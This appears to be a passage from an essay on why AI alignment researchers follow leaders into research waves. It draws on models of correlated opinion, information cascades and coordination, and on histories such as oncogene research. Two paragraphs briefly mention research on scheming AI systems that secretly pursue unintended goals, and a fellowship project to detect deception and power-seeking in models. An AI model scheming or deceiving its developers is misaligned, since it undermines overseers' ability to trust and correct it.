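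Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that agreement can count as evidence even when it is not independent. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate this with a weather forecaster. People who repeat a forecaster's predictions may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable. Alexandra (2014), reviewing a later book by Coady, found the same argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had accepted human-caused warming on the word of a few colleagues, they would know how to recognise competent ones.

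Suppose a newcomer thinks a leader is equally likely to be right 90 per cent of the time or only half the time. The leader's endorsement alone makes a claim 70 per cent likely. A more experienced researcher knows how reliable the leader is and follows only leaders who are right 90 per cent of the time. If the newcomer sees this researcher follow the leader, the newcomer can raise the estimate to 90 per cent, even though the researcher has no independent evidence about the claim.

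This case also meets Goldman's condition. When the leader endorses a claim, the experienced researcher goes along 64 per cent of the time if the claim is true and only 17 per cent if it is false, because most endorsements of false claims come from bad leaders. Coady's objection therefore does not defeat Goldman's test, but people can pass the test without knowing anything about the topic.

A second experienced researcher who follows the leader for the same reason gives the newcomer no further evidence, because the newcomer already knows that the leader is excellent. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* proposes that if someone who knows one person's opinion can predict another's with certainty, the two opinions together are worth no more than one. For example, a student cheating in a logic exam sees that Beth and Chad have the same answer, but that Chad copied it from Beth. Chad's answer adds nothing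 if he would have copied whatever Beth wrote, but it does add something if he checked her working or first made sure that she was good at logic.

People can also be predictable without copying anyone. In another of Barnett's examples, one person judges the sex of chickens by their head movements and millions judge it by their strut. Both methods are 90 per cent accurate, and nobody misapplies them. When the methods disagree about a chicken, each is equally likely to be right, even though millions of people use one and only one person uses the other. Similarly, if a hundred teams evaluate a research tool using the same benchmark, any flaw in the benchmark can mislead them all.

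This suggests looking at who agrees with a leader as well as how many do. When former students have endorsed each of the leader's previous agendas, their endorsement of the next one adds little evidence in its favour. Support from a longstanding critic, or from a researcher who abandons a promising project to join, is better evidence because it is harder to predict.

### How many opinions a list of names is worth

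Suppose that 40 researchers sign a statement supporting a topic, and that each has estimated how much the topic will achieve. The estimates are equally noisy, with variance v, and any two have correlation r. If r is 0, one person's error tells nothing about another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. For n researchers, the average estimate has variance

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of opinions:

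n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The 40 signatories are equivalent to about two independent ones if the correlation between their opinions, r, is 0.5, and to about eight if it is 0.1. The effective number never exceeds 1/r however many people sign, so the limit is two at a correlation of 0.5 and ten at 0.1. At 0.5, the first ten signatories are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and the other thirty add only 0.13.

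Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed this problem for decision makers who consult experts and found that the upper limits on what a group can contribute "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, although it notes that experts agree much more in some fields than in others. Anyone applying the formula to alignment would first have to estimate the correlation, and the answer is very sensitive to it.

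Karge shows how much copying a given correlation implies. In Karge's model, people choose between options, and each copies an equally accurate leader with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgement. The correlation between any two people is the square of that probability. A correlation of 0.5 means they copy the leader 71 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.1 requires copying only 32 per cent of the time, so 40 opinions can carry only as much information as eight independent ones even when people use their own judgement in two cases out of three.

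A group with a low effective number can still judge well. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that how often a majority is right depends on how people come to agree, as well as on the correlation between their judgments. For 40 researchers who are each 70 per cent accurate, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. If each separately decides whether to copy the leader, as in Karge's model, enough of them copy each time that the majority is wrong whenever the leader is. The majority is then right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than a single researcher. But if the whole group copies a single opinion half the time, and everyone judges independently the other half, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time.

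Moderate copying of senior researchers can even be harmless in a large group. If people who would be right 70 per cent of the time on their own copy a leader less than about 29 per cent of the time, more than half of them will tend to choose correctly even when the leader is wrong, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This is true even just below 29 per cent, where the effective number of opinions levels off at a little over twelve.

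An open letter is weaker evidence than a vote, however, because readers rarely know how many people declined to sign. Forty signatures show broader agreement if the organisers approached 50 people than if they approached 400.

### Leaders who rely on one another

The main objection to trusting several leaders is that they consult each other and the same people, so followers count the same evidence twice. Suppose two leaders each ask five colleagues and announce the same majority view, and that such a majority is right 84 per cent of the time. A reader who treats the announcements as independent multiplies the odds and concludes that the leaders are 96 per cent likely to be right. If both asked the same five colleagues, the probability is still 84 per cent, so the reader will be wrong about one time in six rather than the expected one in 27.

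The colleagues may not be independent either. If each of the five copies the same outside source half the time, and that source is also 70 per cent accurate, their majority is right only 75 per cent of the time. A leader who consulted them would think that five opinions had gone into the decision, but would be less accurate than a leader must be for copying to be harmless. This dependence is hard to spot because, as Goldman observes, two experts who have never influenced each other are very often both influenced by the same third person.

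One answer is that double counting makes followers overconfident but doesn't make them wrong to follow. Someone whose own signal is right 70 per cent of the time still does better by copying leaders who are right 84 per cent of the time, even if those leaders all rely on a single opinion. This is a good reply for an individual choosing a project. It is less reassuring for a field, because people who believe they are 96 per cent likely to be right may see little point in paying anyone to work on the alternative.

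Another answer is to correct for the overlap. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine expert opinions that depend on shared information. If two researchers have each seen ten experiments and five are the same, a reader who knows this can count fifteen experiments instead of twenty. Published agendas help readers identify the overlap when they cite their evidence and thank the people who commented on drafts, but private conversations leave no such record.

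Passing opinions from person to person may also filter out bad ones. Coady argues that rumours generally become more credible as they spread, because people tend to repeat only what they find plausible. Alexandra rejects this as a general rule, since people who share a false belief will find false rumours plausible. But he cites research showing that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so over time. He explains that employees have a stake in getting the facts right, several of them usually know something relevant, and in a small, stable workplace people learn whom to trust.

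Alignment researchers also often know one another and care whether a method works, so news that one has failed could spread among them fairly reliably. But nobody yet has the facts to correct a mistaken rumour about which topic will matter in five years.

### Deference among alignment researchers

Alignment researchers disagree about how well their community handles this. The AI news publication Transformer reported some of their complaints in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published the week Google DeepMind changed direction. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the most advanced models, and that without access their work can feel less relevant. The lack of access gives outsiders a reason to defer to company researchers, but it also prevents them from checking whether that deference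 is justified.

But a researcher's employer is a poor guide to whether they have private evidence. According to Transformer, access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more access than academics.

Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. If a company would approve a favourable result whether or not its unpublished evidence agreed, outsiders can learn little about that evidence from the result. They may learn more when a company's researchers publish something that embarrasses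 it.

Goldman cites a comparable case from medicine. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies might have chosen to study their more promising drugs, but a reader would still be unwise to treat the two groups of studies alike.

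The case for relying on familiar people is mostly about speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to assess someone he already knew than a stranger from the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Someone who has to choose a project this month can't wait for independent reviewers and may have little to rely on besides people they know, though neither Altair nor Hobbhahn was arguing that junior researchers should adopt their seniors' opinions.

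The same closeness limits how many separate opinions the leaders hear. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed reasons that safety researchers outside academia had given for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues, including that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. A group like that can pool its members' evidence quickly, but it will miss what other people know. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

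A 2025 paper quoted by Transformer raised a similar worry about research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. The paper said that a small, overlapping set of people had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and it warned of groupthink. It compared the field with 1970s research on teaching language to apes, where enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' behaviour. A reader who counts each scheming paper as an independent opinion will overestimate the support for the findings, though overlapping authorship does not make them false.

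Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If Anthropic's leaders had formed their view by studying models that outsiders could not see, their sentiments might have been a good reason to work on interpretability. Hendrycks is also a prominent researcher, so a student who left interpretability because of his remark would be deferring to a leader too.

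## The view that leaders steer through money, jobs and coordination

A student may reasonably follow a leader to a new topic while still thinking that the leader is wrong. Suppose a doctoral student finds an established topic more promising, but the best-known groups have just moved to a new one. Within two years the new topic will probably have most of the workshops, knowledgeable reviewers and job openings. Few people may then be able to judge a good paper on the established topic, and fewer may cite it.

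Economists call this a coordination problem, because people gain from choosing what others choose. Some of this gain also helps science, since researchers on the same topic can share tools and check one another's results. But because researchers have this reason to follow others, a topic's popularity is weak evidence of how promising they think it is.

People who want to work on the same topics as everyone else have to guess what those topics will be, and the choices of well-informed senior researchers are an obvious clue.

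### How experts can tip a field

Loeper, Steiner and Stewart (2012), in *Influential Opinion Leaders*, analysed what happens when people use that clue. They had consumer products and political uprisings in mind, but their model fits research topics well. They found that the outcome shifts towards what the experts want, even though the followers know the experts' preferences and no single expert has a noticeable effect.

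In research terms, the experts are senior researchers, the followers are newcomers, and both choose between a new topic and an established one. The new topic wins if the share of newcomers who choose it exceeds some threshold. Winning could mean getting most of the jobs and reviewers. At the start, every threshold from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. Each person gets a private signal about the threshold, and the seniors' signals are usually more accurate. The seniors choose first. Each newcomer then sees what a few randomly selected seniors chose, and chooses.

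Private signals here are about which topic will win, whereas in the cascade model they were about which topic was worth working on. Newcomers can therefore learn a lot from a senior researcher even if they don't trust that researcher's scientific judgement.

Most people want to be on the winning side, but they also have preferences of their own. Suppose newcomers prefer the established topic and will join the new one only if they think it has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. Seniors will join at 30 per cent, perhaps because they built the new topic's tools. In both groups, 10 per cent will work on the new topic whatever happens, and another 10 per cent will never leave the established one.

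If newcomers cannot see what the seniors chose, the new topic wins 42 per cent of the time. This figure comes from the case where the contest is exactly tied. In a tie, the signals leave uncommitted newcomers with estimates of the new topic's chances spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so 40 per cent of them are above the 60 per cent they require. Adding the people who always join gives

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42,

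and the new topic wins whenever the threshold is lower than that.

If seniors are much better informed and each newcomer sees one senior's choice, the new topic wins 57 per cent of the time. If each newcomer sees five seniors' choices, it wins 70 per cent of the time. As the number grows, the figure approaches 90 per cent. The established topic then wins only when there are enough newcomers who would never leave it, and the preferences of the other newcomers no longer affect the outcome.

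The newcomers know that seniors favour the new topic, but they cannot correct for this in close contests, where it affects the outcome. Most contests are not close, so the seniors can tell which topic will win, and uncommitted seniors choose it whatever their preferences. Newcomers therefore have good reason to treat a senior's choice as a forecast. In a close contest, the seniors cannot tell which topic will win, and 70 per cent of the uncommitted ones choose the new topic because they like it. The newcomers don't know that the contest is close, so they mistake this preference for a forecast and choose the new topic too, which helps it win.

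This can matter even though close contests are rare when seniors are well informed. The extra newcomers turn what would have been ties into clear wins for the new topic, and narrow losses into ties. Seniors are then unsure about those contests too and choose by preference, which attracts more newcomers. Loeper and colleagues showed that the total shift stays large even when each step is tiny. When they changed the model so that nobody cared what others chose, the experts' preferences stopped mattering as everyone's information improved.

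Experts lose their influence if followers know better than the experts which option will win. In alignment, senior researchers probably know more, because they hear early about vacancies and grants. The influence also disappears if followers know exactly what each expert prefers, because they can then tell from disagreement among uncommitted experts that the contest is close. Rough knowledge of those preferences is not enough to remove it. But newcomers to a small field often have a fair idea of who likes which topic, so the influence is probably weaker there than the figures in my example suggest.

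Experts who would work on a topic whether or not they expected it to win have a different effect, because their choices don't reflect a forecast. Suppose a newcomer sees one senior choose the new topic and another choose the established one. If 10 per cent of seniors are committed to each topic, the two choices cancel out. If only 1 per cent are committed to the new topic, and still 10 per cent to the established one, someone who chooses the new topic is almost certainly forecasting a win, and the pair of choices multiplies the odds of a win by about nine. If 30 per cent are committed to the new topic, the same pair counts against it by 7 to 3. A funder might therefore achieve more by making a topic slightly more attractive to open-minded seniors than by paying a few to champion it. Loeper and colleagues similarly advised companies that offering opinion leaders a discount makes sense, but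 paying them to adopt a product can backfire.

Their evidence is mostly historical. The first demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 were small and the participants were not extremists, yet the crowds grew from several thousand to hundreds of thousands. Later demonstrations organised by groups with more extreme views failed. This pattern fits the model, but it does not show what the people who joined were thinking.

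### How laboratories came to study oncogenes

Cancer research provides better evidence about motives. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, the sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988) studied why many American laboratories took up the same approach to cancer in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The approach combined new techniques for manipulating DNA with oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students and funding officials, and observed laboratory work.

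The US National Institutes of Health introduced a separate category for oncogene projects in 1983, when it funded 54 of them with $5.5 million. In 1987 it funded 648 with $103.2 million. Some of the growth may have come from researchers relabelling their work, but funding for the broader category of genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

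Fujimura argued that the theory spread so fast because it came packaged with standard tools. Until the mid-1970s, researchers had no way to test theories of human cancer at the level of DNA. By 1982 they could buy a laboratory manual with step-by-step recipes and order many of the materials by post. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method for reading DNA sequences, described a student with no sequencing experience who worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months. Laboratories learned from the theory which genes to study with these tools and how to interpret the results.

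The leading oncogene researchers also made it easy for others to join. One group received so many requests for its probes (pieces of DNA used to find particular genes) that a technician spent all day making and posting them. The group eventually handed its stocks to a non-profit supplier.

Different people had different reasons to take up the package. Critics had complained that the National Cancer Institute's programme on cancer viruses had done little for human patients, and oncogenes linked the virologists' work to human disease. Oncogenes also helped the institute's director defend the programme, which had cost almost $1 billion. He told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he explained molecular genetics, but paid attention when he said they all had genes believed to cause cancer.

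Money and jobs mattered a good deal to students. One switched from immunology after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." The student reasoned that it would be good if the work proved significant, and that they could change later if it didn't. A senior investigator explained that new assistant professors have little money and need quick results to win their first grant, so they take a small piece of a popular topic and avoid the hard, fundamental problems. Fujimura concluded that many new researchers joined regardless of whether the work would lead to a cure. She wrote that by 1984 people were joining primarily because it was a bandwagon.

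The growth also made other topics less attractive. The National Cancer Institute expected little or no increase in its budget, so more money for oncogenes meant less for other research. Its spending on chemotherapy research fell by about 30 per cent in six years, although its director said the reasons were scientific.

Fujimura did not count how many people had each motive, and she studied only a bandwagon that succeeded. Almost all her interviewees were also excited about the science. One said the new methods opened up questions that researchers could not otherwise approach. People with both a scientific and a financial reason to join cannot easily say which would have been enough on its own. People who joined for the money could still be joining a good topic. J. Michael Bishop, one of the theory's leading advocates, shared a Nobel prize in 1989 for discovering where the cancer genes in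 viruses come from.

### Mentors, companies and funders in alignment

Newcomers to alignment often first meet a topic as a project offered by a senior researcher. Pranjal Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) examined the projects on offer at four programmes: MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg collected projects and mentors' streams from the programmes' public lists and labelled each with its research themes, treating each project as a bet by senior researchers. These lists are useful for studying senior researchers' influence because they record the options before newcomers choose among them. They show less directly how many people work on each theme, since projects can take different numbers of people and belong to several themes.

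SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. In one, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed to detect deception and power-seeking from a model's internal activity. They took these behaviours from Anthropic's research on misaligned AI agents and had already chosen the general method. A newcomer who joined would help map the relevant patterns of activity but would have had little say in choosing the problem.

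Mentors can also use fellowships to spread their own methods. *Lee Sharkey*, a MATS stream description, presents a technique called SPD as the most likely way to overcome the problems of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Fellows are asked to choose projects that build on SPD or at least draw on its ideas. A fellow who spends months learning the technique will find it easier to continue with it than to learn another.

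Even a mentor who gives fellows complete freedom can choose people who already share the mentor's interests. One MATS applicant, yeedrag (2025), reported in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* spending 22 hours applying, 13 of them on applications to particular streams, without getting a place. The acceptance rate that winter was 8 per cent, according to hearsay that yeedrag repeats. With so many applicants for each place, people have good reason to develop an interest in whatever the mentors offer.

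Fellowship organisers also have influence because they choose the mentors, and they can use it to counter a research wave as well as add to it. For example, after its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability among its projects and to set up an advisory board for selecting mentors.

Some of the most sought-after places are at AI companies. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into stages, using a method it calls "somewhat vibes based". The most competitive stage includes the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships and MATS, with a separate mention of Neel Nanda's MATS stream. SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp are one stage below. Someone who hopes to move up may choose an early project to impress the people who select for the next stage. Companies recruit experienced people similarly. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*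 (Larkin, 2026) lists an Anthropic residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months.

People who control access to models and computing power can steer research without hiring anyone. If a project needs a company's unreleased model, or more computing power than a university can afford, whoever grants access helps decide whether the project happens. Prominent researchers may also discourage outsiders from working on a topic, intentionally or not.

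Funders influence what researchers work on by publishing calls for proposals. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project later that year with £15 million, and offered computing resources as well as grants. A researcher whose idea fits none of a funder's listed areas has a reason to change it before applying. But a list of 21 areas leaves plenty of choice, and a broad call may support topics that no famous team works on.

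Experienced researchers often advise newcomers to fit into an established line of work and go where a respected person is willing to supervise. Some suggest writing down ten project ideas and asking someone senior to pick the best. They argue that most beginners' ideas are bad, and that few people will read work on a question nobody was asking. A newcomer who takes the advice may therefore be relying on the senior person's better judgement or trying to find an audience.

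Critics reply that newcomers can lose good questions this way. A student whose question no expert works on may switch to a similar one that someone can supervise, and after three years of training may no longer find the original interesting. Some suspect that physicists discovered quantum information theory decades late because supervisors had told students that the foundations of quantum mechanics were not a suitable topic. This is hard to check, since nobody knows what those students would have found.

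### When the money follows the evidence

Funders and mentors may themselves be responding to evidence, in which case people who follow the money are indirectly following the evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave experimental results among its reasons for changing direction. If its members now offer fellows different projects, those results will have influenced the fellows' choices, even if the fellows never read them. Similarly, the National Cancer Institute might have funded oncogene research because the early results were good.

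This is a serious objection to treating money as a separate cause, but it doesn't make the followers' motives irrelevant. A funder who supports a topic because of one good experiment may attract a hundred researchers to it. If the funder then takes their arrival as a sign that the topic is promising and gives it more money, he or she is counting the same experiment twice.

One way to separate belief from incentives is to ask people privately what they would work on with a guaranteed salary for five years. In a cascade, followers think the leader's topic is probably better, so most should still choose it. If they joined for jobs and collaborators, many should name something else. It would be best to ask before they join, because people who have spent years on a topic may persuade themselves that they always believed in it.

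Researchers could also study what happens when funding changes for reasons unrelated to a topic's merits, such as a donor losing a fortune. If people leave the topic although nobody has learned anything new about it, incentives must have been keeping some of them there. A call for proposals is harder to interpret, because it both offers money and reveals what the funder thinks. But if readers who aren't eligible to apply move towards its topics as much as eligible researchers do, the money itself probably wasn't the main attraction, although they might still expect jobs and collaborators to follow it.

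Another comparison is between fellowship applicants who narrowly got a place with a mentor and those who narrowly missed one. If both groups are equally likely to be working on the mentor's topic two years later, the place made little difference to what they chose. If the fellows are much more likely to be working on it, the fellowship probably steered them, but it could have done so by convincing them, teaching them skills useful only for that topic, or introducing them to their next employer. Asking both groups how promising they thought the topic was, before and after the fellowship, would help show whether it changed their minds.

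## The view that leaders get credit for waves they did not cause

A sceptic can agree that famous researchers are usually near the front of a wave and still doubt that they caused it. A topic that was going to grow anyway would attract some famous researchers early, and observers would remember them better than the others who joined early.

Popular topics tend to grow slowly, then quickly, then level off. The Bass model, a standard tool in marketing research, produces the same curve in a population of identical people, so the curve alone doesn't show that the rapid growth began because somebody important joined. Watts and Dodds (2007) used this point in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* to question the popular marketing idea that a small minority of opinion leaders largely determines what everyone else adopts.

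### Who can start a large cascade

Watts and Dodds simulated 10,000 people with random connections. Each person adopted something new once the share of their contacts who had adopted it reached that person's threshold. One randomly chosen person adopted first, and the simulation tracked how far adoption spread. A cascade in this model is any chain of adoptions, whether or not people rationally ignore their private signals. "Influentials" were the 10 per cent of people who directly influenced the most others.

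In the main example, the average threshold was 18 per cent. If everyone has that threshold, someone with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent, but someone with six contacts waits for a second. People who adopt after only one contact has are early adopters, and adoption spreads widely only if enough of them are connected to one another. When people have three contacts on average, each early adopter in the chain converts about 1.9 other early adopters, so adoption can keep growing. If the threshold is 30 per cent, only people with three contacts or fewer are early adopters. Each converts about 0.6 others, so the chain soon dies out no matter who started it.

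In Watts and Dodds's simulations, almost anyone could start a large cascade, but only when conditions allowed it. When people had three contacts on average, influentials had about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average. Influentials also tended not to adopt early, because someone with six contacts needed two of them to adopt first. Cascades spread mostly through easily influenced people influencing one another. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind, dryness and fuel rather than on any special property of the spark.

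Influentials did matter when large cascades were only just possible. For example, when people had so many contacts that one contact's example seldom persuaded them, influentials had an effect disproportionate to their reach. They mattered even more when influence was very unequal, with the most influential person reaching 119 people instead of 12. In the sparsest of these unequal networks that still allowed large cascades, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size, though they directly reached only about six times as many people as average. But cascades were generally less successful in the unequal networks, because the early adopters who had to pass the idea on had fewer contacts.

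Watts and Dodds also modeled ideas as spreading like an infection, so that well-connected people are the easiest to influence. Influentials again started only slightly larger cascades, although in sparse networks with very unequal influence they were among the first to adopt. When people belonged to close-knit groups, influentials sometimes started smaller-than-average cascades, apparently because they mostly knew other influentials, who were hard to persuade.

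If research topics spread in the same way, leaders matter most for topics that can barely spread. A topic that many researchers would take up after seeing one colleague work on it can spread with little help from a leader.

### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can rerun a research field to see whether the same topics would become popular again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran that kind of test with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to play, rate and download. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided everyone else at random among eight "worlds", where people also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment the songs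 appeared in random positions on a grid, and in the second they appeared in a column with the most downloaded at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the download counts. In both experiments, the gaps between popular and unpopular songs were bigger in all eight worlds, where people could see the counts, than in that group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

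These worlds produced hits without any famous critics for people to follow. So a hit doesn't need a leader, though the experiment cannot show how much difference a leader would have made.

Early luck may also matter less as time passes. *Leading the Herd astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) inverted the songs' true popularity in a market shown to 12,207 participants. The false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (Van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed six experimental studies, including Salganik and Watts's experiments, and found that the better options were gaining popularity in all of them.

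Van de Rijt argues that a worse option can keep its lead only if people now choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose the worse of two songs on their own, but 95 per cent of the first listeners happen to choose it. If the next group compromises halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55 per cent choose it. The overall share is then 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of a third group choose it. The share keeps falling until the better song leads. Van de Rijt's own experiment ran longer than the earlier ones, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

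Even strong social pressure can fade quickly. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They gave the same wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when the others were unanimous, but only 9 per cent of the time when one person had answered correctly. Van de Rijt also found that bad decisions did not persist in laboratory tests of information cascades, because people paid too little attention to earlier choices. These findings count against the view that a leader's mistake can trap a whole field, and against crediting leaders for good topics that would have succeeded eventually.

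However, popularity didn't make an option more valuable or easier to find in these experiments. A popular research topic offers more jobs and reviewers, so a poor topic could keep its lead for much longer than a poor song.

### How hindsight picks out leaders

Someone who saw only one of the eight worlds would probably think its hits had been bound to succeed. Salganik and colleagues observed that social influence makes people seem to agree more about what is good, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Watts and Dodds thought people make the same mistake about a trend's first followers. Once a trend has succeeded, it is always possible to find something about them that seems to explain the success.

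Suppose that 20 well-known researchers each back a different new topic, and two of the topics take off. Histories of both waves will begin with a famous name, and few people will write about the other 18 topics. To judge whether fame helped, we also need to know how often topics take off without a well-known backer. If 10 out of 100 such topics did, the success rate was 10% in both groups, and there is no sign that fame helped. Even if the well-known researchers' topics had succeeded twice as often, the researchers might have been better at spotting topics that were about to grow.

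Because of the Matthew effect, if three teams take up a topic in the same month, the best-known team will probably get the credit for starting the wave.

An early researcher can also cause a wave even if their status plays no part. In a cascade among equally accurate researchers, anyone who made the same early choices would have had the same effect. This isn't true of a cascade that began because others knew the first person was the best judge.

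### Events that move everyone

A new model, tool or incident can make a topic possible or urgent for a whole field at once. In Watts and Dodds's model, a tool that made a topic easier to try would lower people's thresholds. Lowering them from 30 to 18 per cent, as in the example with three contacts, allows a topic to spread when it otherwise could not. Whoever happens to take it up next may then appear to have started the wave.

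Leaders may also move first because they learn of new developments first. If researchers at an AI company can use a new model two months before everyone else, they can start work on the topics it opens up two months earlier. Outsiders who respond to the model when it comes out will seem to be following the company's researchers, even if they have never read those researchers' work.

In alignment, the arrival of large language models is a likely common cause of leaders and other researchers changing topics. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) is more hopeful about the problem, mainly because of these models' properties and progress in aligning them, and explains why some earlier concerns don't apply to them. A researcher could reach the same conclusion by working with the models, and change topics without waiting for a leader.

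Leaders' influence is harder to separate from the effect of events when both change at the same time. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) described a continuing shift towards AI governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, had turned to policy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made governance research its top recommendation, after four years of recommending technical safety. People who moved into governance might have been following either organisation, or they and both organisations might have been responding to governments' growing interest in AI. The shift continued despite a setback over SB 1047, a proposed Californian law on AI safety, so good political news alone does not explain it.

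Common causes usually explain a wave's timing better than its topic. A new model may open up ten topics, and a leader's choice could then decide which one becomes popular. One way to check is to look at researchers who pay little attention to that leader, perhaps because they work in another country or publish in different venues. If they take up the same topic at about the same time, it would probably have become popular without the leader.

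However, the common cause may be a leader's work. The leading oncogene laboratories mailed their probes to anyone who asked, which allowed many others to work on the topic. In such a case the leaders helped cause the wave, but perhaps not through their status. An unknown laboratory might have had the same effect with the same probes, provided that other researchers had heard of the probes and trusted them.

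### Problems that are easy to work on

Some topics may grow because researchers can soon show progress on them. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

In Wentworth's example, two new researchers spend a few months on different problems. Alice looks for a way to get AI systems to reveal what they know, realises she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their answers. He produces some simple but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. People can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, even though it is hard to measure whether his work will help humanity survive.

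This process can concentrate a field on one topic without anyone copying anyone else. Suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. Each year, 60 per cent of those on the easy problem and 10 per cent of those on the hard one get results, and funders support only people with results. After two years, 36 people are left on the easy problem and one on the hard one.

But the easy problem has also lost 64 people, so this kind of selection cannot produce a wave unless newcomers keep arriving. Wentworth suggests why newcomers might choose easy problems too. He thinks they glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, flinch and turn to something easier, and that friends who treat the easier work as useful encourage them enough to continue. He mainly blames recruitment through student clubs, which in his view attract people who lack the technical background to make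 progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc.

Wentworth also describes how a company might create a leader. The head of an AI company who wants to race ahead meets two prominent safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is far too hard for racing to be acceptable, while the other's views can, with some effort, justify it. The company adopts the second thinker's views and changes them to suit itself even better. Researchers who later see that thinker's approach everywhere may believe the thinker persuaded the company, which in fact chose those views because they helped justify what it already wanted to do.

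Several critics replied that choosing tractable problems is often correct, because the drunk man won't find his keys in the dark but might find them under the light. Wentworth accepts that his selection model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones. He argues in other posts that they are the wrong ones, so someone who rejects that judgement can still accept his explanation of why people choose them.

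Others thought he had overlooked the opposite mistake of spending years on a hard problem without making progress. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so many of those who keep working on what they see as the hard parts may be working on the wrong problem.

Leo Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway. By his estimate, at least 90 per cent of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing towards general AI, yet the technology has advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth replied that he was complaining about which alignment work becomes popular, and that the most popular work was poor. He made an exception for interpretability, where he thought these pressures were not too bad. His explanation is therefore weaker for interpretability, which has had one of the field's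 clearest waves.

His account of recruitment also fits the MATS fellowship badly. In the four or so programmes before he wrote, only about 20 per cent of fellows were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the latest application round, fewer applicants came from student groups than from personal recommendations, posts on X or introductory courses.

MIRI had promoted theoretical work on the foundations of intelligent agents. According to one response, when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that all such work was doomed. If so, some researchers left the hard problems partly because a prominent organisation had given up, and not just because of tractability.

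### Listeners and scientists

Leaders may have more influence in alignment than in these models and experiments. Watts and Dodds studied word of mouth and deliberately left out media figures, and they thought a popular blogger was more like a newspaper columnist than a trusted friend. They also knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others, but a leading alignment team can reach many more people than that with a single post. The simulations with very unequal influence are therefore a better guide to alignment. Even these may understate a leader's influence, because they give every contact's example equal weight. One announcement from Google DeepMind might be enough to persuade a student who would otherwise need to see two ordinary colleagues take up a topic.

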